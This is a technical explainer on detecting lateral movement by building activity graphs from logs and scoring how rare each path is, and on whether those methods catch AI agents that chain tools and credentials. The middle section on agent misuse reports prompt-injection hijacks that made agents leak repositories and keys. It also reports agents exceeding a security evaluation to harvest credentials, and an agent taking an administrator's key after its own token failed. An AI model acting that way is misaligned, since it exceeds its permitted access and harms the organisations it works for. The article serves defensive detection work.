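# Scoring attack paths to detect AI agents that chain tools and credentials

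## Lateral movement, credentials and AI agents

Lateral movement is an intruder's movement from the first compromised machine or account to others inside the same organisation. The first machine is rarely the one the intruder wants. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), a study of 15 months of logins at the storage company Dropbox, gives the usual reason, which is that an employee who falls for a fraudulent email can seldom reach all of the organisation's secrets from their own laptop. The intruder's goal may be the data on one server, or ransomware on every machine. Defenders look for lateral movement by joining login records into paths and scoring how unusual each path is. AI agents now also work across many systems with borrowed credentials, which raises the question of whether the same method can catch an agent that reaches something outside its remit.

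### A break-in, hop by hop

Suppose an accountant opens a malicious attachment and an intruder gains control of her laptop. She logs in to a shared file server most days, and the intruder uses her account to do the same. Last month an administrator ran a maintenance script on that server and left a password in the script. The intruder reads the password, uses it to log in from the file server to the payroll database as the administrator, and copies the salaries.

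A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, a key, a token or an open session. The receiving machine checks that the credential is valid and that the account has permission. Both logins pass, because the accountant does use the file server and the administrator does look after payroll. Only someone who puts the logins in order can see that whoever was acting as the accountant ended up inside a database that the accountant has no right to open.

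A path is a chain of causally connected steps by one actor, and each step is a hop. The originating principal is the person or account on whose behalf the path began, in this case the accountant, and it stays the same whatever credentials later hops use. A credential switch is a hop that uses a credential other than the originating principal's own, as the hop into payroll does.

Intruders can hardly avoid switching to someone else's credentials. Ho and colleagues argue that intruders generally move to reach a machine their first victim could not, which requires another user's access. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1078 Valid Accounts* warns that where the permissions of local, domain and cloud accounts overlap, an intruder may pivot from one account to another and gain administrator access to the whole enterprise. MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue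 of attack techniques, gives examples from two criminal groups. FIN6 moved between machines using credentials taken from those where it had gathered usernames and password hashes, and FIN7 harvested administrators' credentials.

MITRE's entry on lateral movement covers the use of password hashes, login tickets, application tokens and web session cookies, as well as passwords. MITRE also notes that legitimate credentials combined with the system's own tools may be stealthier than software the intruder brings along. Some of the listed techniques need no login, such as exploiting a flaw in a remote service or planting malicious code in a shared folder, so a detector that monitors only logins will miss them.

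### What the logs hold

Turcotte, Kent and Hash (2017), in *Unified Host and Network Data Set*, released about 90 days of Windows events from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The events they selected are fairly representative of the raw data. Windows gives each type of event a number. Event 4624 records a successful login and includes a code for its type, such as 3 for a login over the network or 10 for a remote interactive session. Event 4648 records a login attempt with explicit credentials, which happens when a program supplies an account name and password itself instead of relying on the session it runs in. Event 4688 records the start of a process. When one machine logs in to another, the receiving machine records the login and its source.

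The payroll machine in the story would hold a 4624 event listing the time, the administrator's account and the file server as the source, but not the accountant's name. Ho and colleagues worked with much the same fields, plus whether each machine was a server or an individual user's computer, and had the same problem. The username in a login record identifies only the account that was logged in to. An analyst has to infer from earlier logins who was using that account, and real logs do not always contain enough information to tell.

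On cloud platforms, by contrast, most activity consists of requests to a programming interface (API calls) with a token attached. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain and several other countries, recommends logging all read and write operations on a cloud's control plane, the layer through which customers administer their resources. It recommends that each record include an accurate timestamp, a session identifier, source and destination addresses, the user, the command and a unique identifier to help analysts link events.

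Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, keeps its own audit log. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, each request to the cluster generates events that show an administrator what happened, when, who initiated it, on what object and from where, though a policy determines how much of this the cluster stores. "Who" means the account that the credential belongs to, so the payroll problem applies here too.

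Rebuilding a chain also depends on how long logs are kept. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and that default retention periods are often too short. If the file server's log has been deleted by then, the login to payroll will look like an ordinary administrator's login.

### Signature and anomaly detection

Signature detection compares activity with patterns from known attacks, such as the name of a malicious file, a sequence of bytes, or a command with no legitimate use on that machine. It works very well on attacks that have already been described but poorly on new ones, and a small change, like a new file name, can defeat it. Simple signatures also examine one event at a time, so they miss attacks made up of individually ordinary events.

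Anomaly detection records normal activity over a training period of days or weeks, then flags departures from this benign baseline. It can expose an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also raises false alarms. For example, a maintenance job that runs once a month may fall outside the training period and will then trigger an alert when it runs. The baseline is also hard to keep accurate. It goes stale without updates, but if it updates continuously, a patient intruder can shift it in small steps. If an intruder is already inside during training, the baseline will include their activity as normal.

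Both methods are old. NIST, the US standards institute, published the standard American text on the subject, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, in 2007 and has not issued a new edition since. It drafted a revision in 2012 but retired it unfinished because the comments on the draft no longer reflected current technology or threats.

Signature-based detection would find almost nothing in the payroll break-in, because the intruder used valid passwords and the tools already on the machines, a practice known as living off the land. An anomaly detector might flag the login if the administrator had never before logged in to payroll from the file server, but such first-time logins are common in large organisations. Ho and colleagues calculate that a rule alerting on every login with no precedent in recent history would have raised more than 24,000 alerts on their data,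 even after they had removed printing jobs, routine automation and other logins that gave nobody real access. In *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*, Larroche (2025), of the French cybersecurity agency, likewise attributes many rare connections to harmless errors and legitimate work. The rarity of a single login is therefore too weak a signal, which is the reason to score whole paths.

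### How an AI agent calls tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, usually called the harness or runtime, sends it the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the loop continues until the model returns a final answer.

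Each such request to an outside function is a tool call. It may read a file, query a customer database or run a shell command. Shell access gives an agent much wider power because the agent can start almost any program on the machine as a subprocess. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that the agent's own safeguards do not observe what those subprocesses do.

Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. The host is the application that the user sees, such as a coding assistant. A client inside the host passes tool calls to a server, which carries them out. The server runs either as a process on the user's machine or as a remote service on the web.

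A remote server often connects the client to another service, such as GitHub or Slack. It checks the client's credential and then presents a different one to that service, so a single benign tool call can use two credentials across two services. Zhou and colleagues found this design in 81 of the 119 remote servers they could test end to end.

### How agents hold credentials

Every call an agent makes uses a credential that the harness, the tool or the machine holds. Where that credential comes from strongly affects what appears in the logs.

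A delegated token is the tidiest arrangement. Under OAuth, the common standard for this, the user logs in to a service and approves the agent's access. The service then issues a token that lets the agent act for the user within certain permissions, known as scopes. OAuth can preserve the identities of both the user and the agent. Ganesan explains that its token-exchange extension has separate fields for the subject, on whose behalf the call is made, and the actor making it. But the permissions are still coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of email.send, a scope that lets an agent send email but doesn't specify the task or the recipient.

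An agent may instead run under a service account, an account that belongs to a program. The modern form is a workload identity, which a platform issues to running software and replaces often. Both identify the software but not the user whose request it is carrying out.

According to Ganesan, coding agents in practice inherit whatever credentials are on the developer's machine, such as an SSH key for logging in to servers, a GitHub access token, a cloud profile, or a package-publishing token in a configuration file. These are bearer secrets, meaning that anyone with a copy can use them, from any machine, for everything they permit. A service that receives such a secret cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also stresses.

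Even a good identity tends to get lost as a call passes between systems. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a call that passes through an orchestrating program, a tool gateway and a downstream service, where no component past the first point at which the encrypted connection ends can identify the original caller.

Zhou and colleagues have the best independent count of how common each arrangement is. They found 7,973 live remote MCP servers through security search engines and recorded how each one authenticated its clients.

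| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers sampled for the first row were tests or demonstrations, so the row is less alarming than it appears. However, one was a company's customer database with more than 5,000 records. The count also leaves out servers reachable only from a company's internal network, which may matter more for lateral movement. Ganesan cites a separate analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Static keys are common in both studies, and their results probably differ because one covered published code and the other covered running web services.

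The evidence from inside organisations comes mostly from surveys. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on 228 IT and security professionals surveyed in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 52% named an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% the agent's own identity and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could give several answers, and many organisations evidently mix these arrangements.

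Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the results call for some caution, especially the headline figure of 68%. The Cloud Security Alliance announced the survey under the title *More Than Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*, but 32% of respondents said they could tell the two apart "very clearly", and the remaining 68% includes everyone who chose a weaker answer. Attribution is patchy but not absent, since 69% of respondents agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever initiated it.

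### Three cases of agent misuse

An agent can end up somewhere it should not be for quite different reasons, and a detector that handles one may fail on another.

An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a bug report that the model then follows as if they came from its user. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. One broad token covered all of these repositories. In a 2026 case, a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which leaked secret keys from their environment through the code-hosting site itself.

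An agent can overstep without an attacker's involvement when it works around an obstacle to its assigned task, for example by taking an administrator's key from a configuration file after its own token fails. The most serious known case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that intrusion, agents running on OpenAI models left the expected bounds of a security evaluation and, according to The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026), harvested credentials in production systems.

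An outside attacker may also bring their own agent. The defender then has no record of the agent's instructions or tool calls, only the traces it leaves in ordinary logs. A 2025 attack on Nx, a set of software development tools, was similar, but the attacker used the victims' own agents, which ran under the victims' accounts. Malicious versions of the package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, according to Ganesan, partly by invoking AI command-line tools that the victims had already installed.

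The logic that detects an intruder's chain may also detect the overstepping agent with the administrator's key, whose path closely resembles the payroll break-in. It begins under one identity, switches to another and reaches somewhere the first could not go. The hijacked agent with the broad GitHub token is harder to detect this way because it never switched credentials or exceeded its permissions. Ho and colleagues also designed their detector for intruders who move by hand, and assumed that every move between machines leaves a login record, whereas much of what an agent does is a series of API calls under a token it already holds. Legitimate agent work routinely crosses systems and identities too, so a chain that would be strong evidence of an intrusion in the accountant's case may be normal for an agent.

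## Building a graph from host and login logs

A detector joins separate log events into paths by building a graph. The nodes are things like machines, processes and files, and the edges are the events that connect them.

Security researchers use "attack graph" to mean two things. One is a map of the steps an intruder could take, which defenders build in advance from known permissions and weaknesses. The other is a record of what happened, which software builds from logs. Detection relies on the record, which is more clearly called an "activity graph."

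### Attack graphs

Penetration testers used to draw attack graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004) include in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. The inputs are the services and flaws on each host, the connections the network allows, the hosts that accept each other's logins without a password, and a list of individual attacks. Each attack has preconditions (what the intruder must already have and what must be true of the network) and effects on the intruder and the network. A model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach, then finds every sequence of attacks that ends in a state the defender wants to rule out.

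In the paper's example, the intruder wants administrator rights on a database host behind a firewall. One path has four steps. The intruder exploits the login service on host 1, overwrites a file on host 2 so that host 2 trusts host 1, logs in from host 1 to host 2 without a password, and exploits a local program there to become administrator. This network took about five seconds to analyse. With two more hosts, four more attacks and more vulnerabilities, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build.

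*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) greatly reduced the computation needed by assuming that gaining a privilege never removes any of an intruder's other options. The order of the steps then doesn't matter, so the program only has to accumulate facts about what the intruder can reach. Their number grows polynomially with the size of the network, whereas the number of possible states grows exponentially. MulVAL analysed a synthetic network of 2,000 hosts in 15.8 seconds.

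It takes six inputs: reported vulnerabilities, the configuration of each host, the traffic that the firewalls allow, the accounts each person holds, rules for how all these interact, and a policy on who may access which data. MulVAL expresses them in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. Its central rule, in plain words, is that an attacker can run code on a host as user U if three conditions hold:

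- a program on the host has a flaw that gives a remote attacker the program's privileges;
- the program runs as U and listens on some port;
- the attacker can send traffic to that port.

Another rule lets anyone who can run code on one host send traffic wherever the firewall allows that host to connect. Ou and colleagues apply these rules to a network with a web server, a file server and workstations:

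1. The web server accepts traffic from the internet, and its web software has a remotely exploitable flaw. The attacker can therefore run code on the web server.
2. The firewall lets the web server connect to the file server, where a flawed file-sharing service runs as root, the administrator account. The attacker can therefore run code on the file server as root.
3. The workstations load their programs from a directory on the file server. The attacker can replace one of those programs and gains access to a workstation when an employee runs it. The attacker can therefore read the project plan stored there, which the policy forbids.

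The derivation doesn't depend on whether anyone attacks, so an attack graph of the accountant's network would have looked the same on the day of the payroll break-in as on the day before. It might also have missed the intruder's route, since none of MulVAL's inputs would include the fact that an administrator had left a password in a script. Attack graphs help defenders decide in advance which flaws to patch and which permissions to remove, but detecting an intrusion in progress requires a graph of events.

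### From log lines to edges

The two main kinds of activity graph are login graphs and provenance graphs. In a login graph, the nodes are machines and the edges are logins between them. *Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning* (Powell, 2021) calls this an authentication graph. A provenance graph is more detailed. Its nodes are processes, files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections), and its edges are events such as reading a file or starting a program. *SoK* (Inam, Chen and colleagues) describes it as a dependency graph, parsed from audit logs, that explains how a system reached its present state.

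A login graph needs only login records, but a provenance graph needs audit logs from every machine it covers. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018), which describes a detector of the same name, reports that a single machine can produce tens of millions of events a day.

The builder then has to work out which names refer to the same thing. One log may give a machine's name and another its network address. On many networks that address can belong to a different machine the next day, so the builder has to look up which machine held it at the time of the event. Operating systems also reuse process numbers, so the builder has to identify each process by its host and start time as well as its number.

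The payroll break-in might leave these six log lines, simplified here. FS01 is the file server (10.0.2.8), and PAY01 is the payroll machine (10.0.9.5).

| | Log line | Edge | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `09:02 FS01 login account=accountant source=10.0.4.17` | laptop → file server | Login |
| 2 | `09:04 FS01 start powershell pid=4312 parent=explorer account=accountant` | explorer → powershell | Provenance |
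| 3 | `09:05 FS01 read pid=4312 file=maintenance.ps1` | maintenance.ps1 → powershell | Provenance |
| 4 | `09:07 FS01 connect pid=4312 from=10.0.2.8:51544 to=10.0.9.5:5985` | powershell → socket | Provenance |
| 5 | `09:07 PAY01 login account=dbadmin source=10.0.2.8:51544` | file server → payroll | Login |
| 6 | `09:09 PAY01 read pid=2210 file=salaries.db account=dbadmin` | salaries.db → process 2210 | Provenance |

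Edges in a provenance graph follow the flow of information, so when a process reads a file, the edge goes from the file to the process. Each edge has a timestamp, because an event can only influence later events.

Lines 1 and 5 form a two-hop path in the login graph, with a change of account on the second hop. The two lines don't prove that the second login continued the first, so a detector such as Hopper has to infer the link.

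The provenance graph makes the link directly, because port 51544 in line 5 matches the connection in line 4. That connection belongs to process 4312, which the accountant's session started. To extend the path to the salaries, the builder would also need an event showing that PAY01 started process 2210 for that login.

One missing type of event can break such a path. RapSheet, a prototype presented in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020), runs on top of a commercial product that records activity on each machine. Many of the simulated attacks on Windows worked partly through messages between system components. The product did not record these messages, so the graphs were disconnected until Hassan and colleagues collected the messages separately. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response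 Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) points out that most academic work uses detailed Linux or Unix logs, whereas Windows produces much noisier graphs and commercial products still record less detail.

Graph builders also remove repeated and routine events. RapSheet merges repeated events of the same type between the same two nodes into one edge, keeping the latest time. HOLMES learns from benign activity which suspicious-looking events are routine, and ignores them later. This filter can hide an attack, so HOLMES also checks how much data moved. For example, the web server nginx reads the system's password file once when it starts. If an intruder takes over nginx and reads the file again, the total data read exceeds the learned amount and the filter no longer applies.

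### Dependency explosion

A browser left open all morning has read from hundreds of connections. When it writes a file, an ordinary audit log doesn't record which connection the contents came from, so a cautious graph builder has to treat them all as possible causes. If every event has k possible causes, tracing back d steps gives k^d candidate paths, or 100,000 paths for 10 causes and five steps.

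Login graphs have the same problem. If 40 people are logged in to the file server when someone connects from there to payroll, the payroll login has 40 possible origins. If each of those people reached the file server through an equally busy server, 1,600 possible paths lead to the payroll login. Many of these paths share events, so the graph grows more slowly than the number of paths, but a detector that scores paths still has to choose among them.

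In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu measured the effect on a simulated attack. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails, one of which linked to a malicious page. The page delivered a program that opened a backdoor. Tracing back from the backdoor through the standard Linux audit log produced a graph with 354 edges, including 225 connections to the browser, any of which could have been the source. An accurate graph of the attack needed only 23 edges.

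The simplest remedy is a time window, which keeps only the causes close in time to their effect. It did badly in this case because the browser saved the file after a delay, 21 harmless connections were active in between, and the connection closest in time was to Google. Time windows also work poorly against intruders who may wait weeks between hops. An earlier method, which cut each process's history wherever the process read from the network, reduced the graph to 145 edges but also removed the link to the malicious email.

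Lee and colleagues instead split long-running programs into units. Such programs usually spend their time in a loop that handles one request, email or click per pass, and all 94 applications they examined had this structure. Their tool, BEEP, finds the loops by running each program on training examples, then modifies the program to log where each pass begins and ends and when one pass hands data to another. That produced the 23-edge graph. Across three case studies the graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from standard auditing, with less than 1.4% added running time. However, every program that matters has to be modified, and BEEP may not record a hand-over that never occurs in training.

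Tagging avoids much of the backward search. The system tags data when it arrives from an untrusted source and copies the tag to every process and file that the data influences. HOLMES similarly passes pointers to earlier attack steps forward through the graph, so it doesn't have to search millions of events each time. However, tags spread too easily. If a compromised web server writes one line to a log file, every program that later reads the file is tagged too. HOLMES therefore counts how many separate programs an attacker would have to take over to control the whole flow, and ignores links where the count exceeds a limit. This could miss an attacker whose influence does pass through several unrelated programs.

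Data reduction deletes events that seem unlikely to matter, mainly to keep the rest for longer. By default, the product RapSheet is built on sets aside one gigabyte on each machine, enough for a few days of logs or perhaps a week. RapSheet removes a file or a finished process from the graph if it raised no alert and no alert led to it. This cut 63% of edges on average and up to 87% on some machines, so the same space held about 2.7 times as much history.

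Hassan and colleagues show that the deletions preserve every causal link between alerts, including future ones. But the start of a path may be lost, because RapSheet can delete a process that raised no alert and has ended, even if a program it started raises an alert the following week. That deletion may also remove the record of the originating principal.

### Mapping events to attack stages

Even a clean graph of files and processes is hard for an analyst to read, and most of the activity in it is harmless. HOLMES and RapSheet were designed to solve this by mapping low-level events to the stages of a typical intrusion. Their results are several years old, but their designs still influence the field.

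HOLMES uses rules that combine an event with conditions on what came before. For example, starting a command shell counts as gaining a foothold only if the process that starts it has a close enough causal link to a process that already matched a rule for initial compromise. Matched rules become the nodes of a much smaller graph, with up to seven stages: initial compromise, foothold, privilege escalation, internal reconnaissance, lateral movement, completing the mission and covering tracks.

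Each stage gets the severity of its worst event, from 2 for low to 10 for critical, or 1 if nothing matched. HOLMES raises these numbers to weights that increase from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last, then multiplies them. For an attack with a critical initial compromise, a medium foothold, high-severity reconnaissance and data theft, and a medium clean-up, this gives

10^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 8^1.4 × 8^1.6 × 6^1.7 ≈ 1.16 million.

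Multiplication means that several connected stages score far higher than one alarming event.

Milajerdi and colleagues first tested HOLMES on nine attacks that professional testers carried out for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The lowest-scoring attack, which was incomplete and did no harm, scored 608. The highest-scoring benign activity scored 338, so any threshold between the two would have separated all nine attacks from the benign activity. But Milajerdi and colleagues already had both sets of scores when they worked out the best threshold. Every attack also stayed on a single host, so none of the scores includes lateral movement.

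A two-week live test was harder because the machines could connect to each other, and Milajerdi and colleagues fixed the threshold at 1,378 beforehand without knowing what attacks to expect. They observed no missed attacks, but some benign activity crossed the threshold. These false alarms came from system administrators who logged in over SSH from addresses that HOLMES did not trust. HOLMES then added the severity of everything they did to the same score.

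The proposed fix is to stop treating processes as untrusted when they start through a server that checks the user's login. That would prevent the alarms that administrators set off, but an intruder with a stolen password would pass the same check, so the intruder's processes would no longer be treated as untrusted either. Another two weeks of benign activity produced no false alarms.

RapSheet starts from alerts raised by a commercial product. The product's rules cover techniques in MITRE's catalogue, many of which are also everyday behaviour, like deleting a file. RapSheet finds the earliest alert on a causal chain, traces forward to every later alert that depends on it, and sorts them by time. It then looks for the longest sequence of alerts that follows the usual order of an intrusion and multiplies their scores. It skips alerts that don't fit that order, so an intruder can't lower the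 score by adding out-of-order steps.

Hassan and colleagues ran the product for a week on 34 machines that a software team was using for ordinary work, while testers simulated attacks on three of them. It raised 58,096 alerts, and 1,104 of them (1.9%) came from the attacks. RapSheet grouped the alerts into 681 graphs. Five contained attacks, and three of those five were variations on one simulation. When the threshold was low enough to catch all five, about 15 of the 676 benign graphs (2.2%) also scored above it.

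An analyst would therefore have had around 20 graphs to read for the week instead of 58,096 alerts. However, the 2.2% false positive rate is per graph of alerts, so it can't be compared with a rate per login or per event. Five attack graphs are also very few for setting a threshold.

Hassan and colleagues criticise HOLMES for assuming that an organisation keeps all its logs forever, and for using only 16 rules, against the 67 in their own test of RapSheet. A detector with fewer rules raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. However, RapSheet's results are no more informative about lateral movement than those of HOLMES. RapSheet can flag an outgoing remote-desktop connection as a sign of lateral movement, but the experiments treated each machine in isolation, without following paths between them. Hassan and colleagues argue that their graphs keep enough information to connect machines,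 but leave that step to future work.

### Automated graph construction

Most provenance systems depend on hand-written rules to extract processes, files and events from each log format, and a small change to the format can break them. Ghosh, Klair and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation*, use language models to write the rules instead. Their system, Auto-Prov, works in four steps:

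1. It groups incoming log lines by format and picks a few examples of each.
2. A large model, GPT-4o, extracts the entities, the event and its direction from each example. It does the last part seven times and takes a majority vote.
3. A smaller model, LLaMA-3, writes text-matching rules that reproduce those answers, and Auto-Prov applies the rules to the full stream of logs. Running a large model on every line would cost far too much.
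4. LLaMA-3 labels each process or file by its function, such as "document editor". If it doesn't recognise a name, Auto-Prov borrows the label of whatever behaves most similarly.

Ghosh and colleagues then trained existing anomaly detectors on the resulting graphs and compared them with the same detectors trained on hand-built graphs. They measured AUC-ROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious item above a random benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ATLAS, a collection of Windows, browser and DNS logs, the average for two detectors rose by 0.15, from about 0.50 to 0.65. On THEIA, a set of Linux logs from DARPA, they report an average gain of 0.23, but the gains they list for the four individual detectors average 0.18, and reach 0.23 only if Kairos is left out.

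The gains are substantial even at the lower figure, but most alerts may still be wrong. AUC-PR, which is high only when the top-ranked items are mostly malicious, averaged no more than 0.016 for any detector on THEIA. More encouragingly, three of the four detectors reached the maximum score on a measure of whether at least one part of each attack ranks near the top.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the new graphs and the labels separately. For one THEIA attack, a malicious browser extension, the OCR-APT detector scored 0.65 on the hand-built graph. Adding the labels to that graph lowered the score to 0.34, which is worse than guessing. The new graph scored 0.70 without labels and 0.83 with them. Labels seem to help only when the graph's edges are sound.

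Only GPT-4o could extract edges from all three types of ATLAS log. The other models either handled just the Windows logs or failed completely. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their failures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Using a language model this way also exposes it to prompt injection, because an intruder can choose some of the text in the logs, such as file names and web addresses. Ghosh and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model.

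## Scoring paths by how rare they are

An activity graph of a large network contains millions of paths, almost all of them harmless, and analysts can read only a few. Most detectors select paths to show them by measuring how rare each edge is in the benign baseline and combining these measurements into a score for each path.

### From edges to paths

The simplest measure of rarity is the number of days on which a connection appears. *Latte* (Liu, Stokes and colleagues, 2018), which describes a Microsoft detector, calculates the probability of a connection from one machine to another as the fraction of the past 90 days on which it occurred. A connection that appears on 60 days has a probability of 0.67, and one that appears on a single day has 0.011.

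*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) instead divides the number of times an event has happened by the number of times the same source did the same kind of thing to any destination. The choice of divisor matters for busy programs. If a backup program writes to the same 500 files every night, each of those edges has a probability of 1 by a daily count but only 0.002 by NoDoze's measure.

Many detectors convert the probability p into a surprise, −log2 p, measured in bits. An event that is certain to happen has a surprise of 0 bits, an event with a probability of one half has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. An edge that has never appeared before has a probability of 0, which makes its surprise infinite. Latte avoids this by including the day under examination in the count, so no edge can have a probability below 1/90. NoDoze keeps the zero, so a single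 new event gives the whole path the maximum score, however ordinary the rest of it is.

Suppose the intruder in the payroll break-in continues from the payroll machine to a backup server. The laptop connected to the file server on 60 of 90 days, the file server to payroll on one, and payroll to the backup server on nine. The surprises are 0.6, 6.5 and 3.3 bits. For comparison, a harmless job copies files along a chain of 12 hops every second day, so each hop has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 1 bit.

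| Path score | Intruder (3 hops) | Copying job (12 hops) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.00074 | 0.00024 |
| Sum of surprises | 10.4 bits | 12 bits |
| Rarest edge | 6.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Average surprise | 3.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Sum minus 1 bit per hop | 7.4 bits | 0 bits |

The product and the sum always rank paths in the same order, because adding surprises is the same as multiplying probabilities. Both make the copying job look more suspicious than the intruder. Every hop multiplies the product by at most 1, so a path can look rare just by being long. Scoring a path by its rarest edge alone mostly avoids this, but then a path with one strange hop can score the same as one with three.

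Dividing the score by the number of hops gives the average per hop, which ranks the intruder first again. NoDoze's correction is closer to the last row. Hassan and colleagues measured how quickly the average score rose with path length in a sample of false alerts, then multiplied each hop's probability by a constant to cancel the rise. If a typical harmless hop has a probability of 0.5, that constant is 2, which is the same as subtracting 1 bit per hop.

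An intruder can exploit either correction by adding ordinary hops. Six extra hops, each with a probability of 0.9, would cut the intruder's average from 3.5 to 1.3 bits and the corrected sum from 7.4 to 2.3. Latte avoids this by scoring only two-hop paths.

Multiplying also assumes that the hops are independent, which Liu and colleagues accept to keep the maths simple. The assumption fails for the copying job, whose 12 hops always happen together. The true probability of its path is 0.5, about 2,000 times the product. Counting whole paths instead of edges would fix this, but there are too many to count. Even after removing the busiest machines, Liu and colleagues found 70 million two-hop paths, 1.6 billion three-hop paths and 52 billion four-hop paths in one organisation's logs.

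### Learning which logins are normal

Many logins are new but unsurprising. When a salesperson gets a new desktop, every login from it is new, although the rest of the sales department logs in to the same application from similar desktops every day. The detector in *Detecting Structurally Anomalous Logins Within Enterprise Networks* (Siadati and Memon, 2017) handles this by learning patterns among types of users and machines instead of individual users and machines.

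Siadati and Memon had five months of logins from a global financial company, with 33,151 computer names. They also had eight attributes for each login: the account's type and business unit, and the type, application and location of both machines. The detector works in four steps:

1. It takes four months of past logins and lists every combination of attributes that describes each one, such as "sales staff, from a sales desktop, to the sales application's server".
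2. It calculates how widespread each combination is. If 60% of all sales desktops have logged in to that server, the combination scores 0.6 for its source machines. Users and destination machines get similar scores.
3. It keeps the combinations that score above a threshold as normal patterns. There were about 200,000 of them.
4. It accepts a new login if it fits a pattern, or if the same account regularly made the same connection in the past. Otherwise it raises an alert.

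"Regularly" means on more than 10% of past days, so an intruder can't make a login normal by repeating it a few times.

To test the detector on known attacks, Siadati and Memon simulated intruders on randomly chosen workstations. Each intruder could use any credential active on the workstation and tried to log in to five random machines. The detector caught 82% of the 150 malicious logins and wrongly flagged 0.3% of benign logins. Random destinations probably make the test too easy, because a real intruder will often choose machines that the stolen account has some reason to visit. Powell (2019), in *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies*, makes a similar criticism. A database administrator's account may work only on database servers, so an intruder who steals it will stay within the normal pattern.

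The results on real logins were weaker. The detector raised 578 alerts on one day's 177,000 logins. Three security analysts reviewed a random sample of 80 alerts and marked 11 as suspicious, but they didn't have time to confirm whether any was an attack. If the sample was representative, about 500 of the day's alerts were false. The detector also judges each login separately, so it can't use the rest of the path as evidence.

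### Joining rare paths to other evidence

Latte scores two-hop paths built from the log of Kerberos, the protocol that Windows networks use to check identities. The two hops must be less than two hours apart. When analysts already know that one machine is compromised, Latte's rarity score works well on its own. Liu and colleagues studied a real attack in which the intruder moved through four computers in just over an hour. The path made up of the intruder's first two hops ranked first among the 22,793 two-hop paths that started from the first computer.

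The score was almost useless without a known starting point. Liu and colleagues evaluated it with a penetration test on Microsoft's own network, in which a professional tester played the intruder. On the second day, the tester's two paths had the lowest possible score, but so did tens of millions of the other 265 million two-hop paths. On the third day, each of the tester's paths included an edge that had appeared on three days instead of one, which dropped them to about 220 millionth place.

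Latte therefore looks separately for signs that someone on one machine has run a program on another. It searches for a newly installed service or scheduled task, then for an earlier network login by the same account and a later start of the program that the service or task runs. It also checks whether the account opened the shared folder that administrators use to copy files to a machine. Administrators do all this legitimately with tools such as PsExec, and intruders often use the same tools.

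This search raised 45 alerts on the second day, and two of them came from the tester. Liu and colleagues then kept only the paths that included a machine with an alert. The tester's two paths were now the only ones with the lowest score. The top five results contained two malicious paths, which was 40% of the malicious paths Liu and colleagues were looking for (the recall).

Combining the signals is a large improvement, since neither was good enough alone, but the result comes from one test and Liu and colleagues call it inconclusive. They don't report a false positive rate for the combined detector. It would miss an intruder who waits more than two hours between hops. Latte also removes machines with 10,000 or more connections to keep the graph manageable, so it would miss an intruder who passes through one of them.

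NoDoze starts from the other end, with alerts that a commercial product has already raised, and uses rarity to decide which of them deserve attention. It processes each alert as follows:

1. It traces backward and forward from the alert through the provenance graph and collects the paths that pass through it, up to a maximum length.
2. It looks up how often each event on those paths has happened across the organisation. Repeats on the same machine on the same day count once, which makes it harder for an intruder to turn a strange event into a normal one.
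3. It adjusts each event's probability for the items at its two ends. For example, it treats executable files as more suspicious than temporary ones.
4. It multiplies the results along each path, with the correction for length, and subtracts the product from 1 to get an anomaly score.
5. It merges the most anomalous paths into a small graph for the analyst and ranks the alert by its score.

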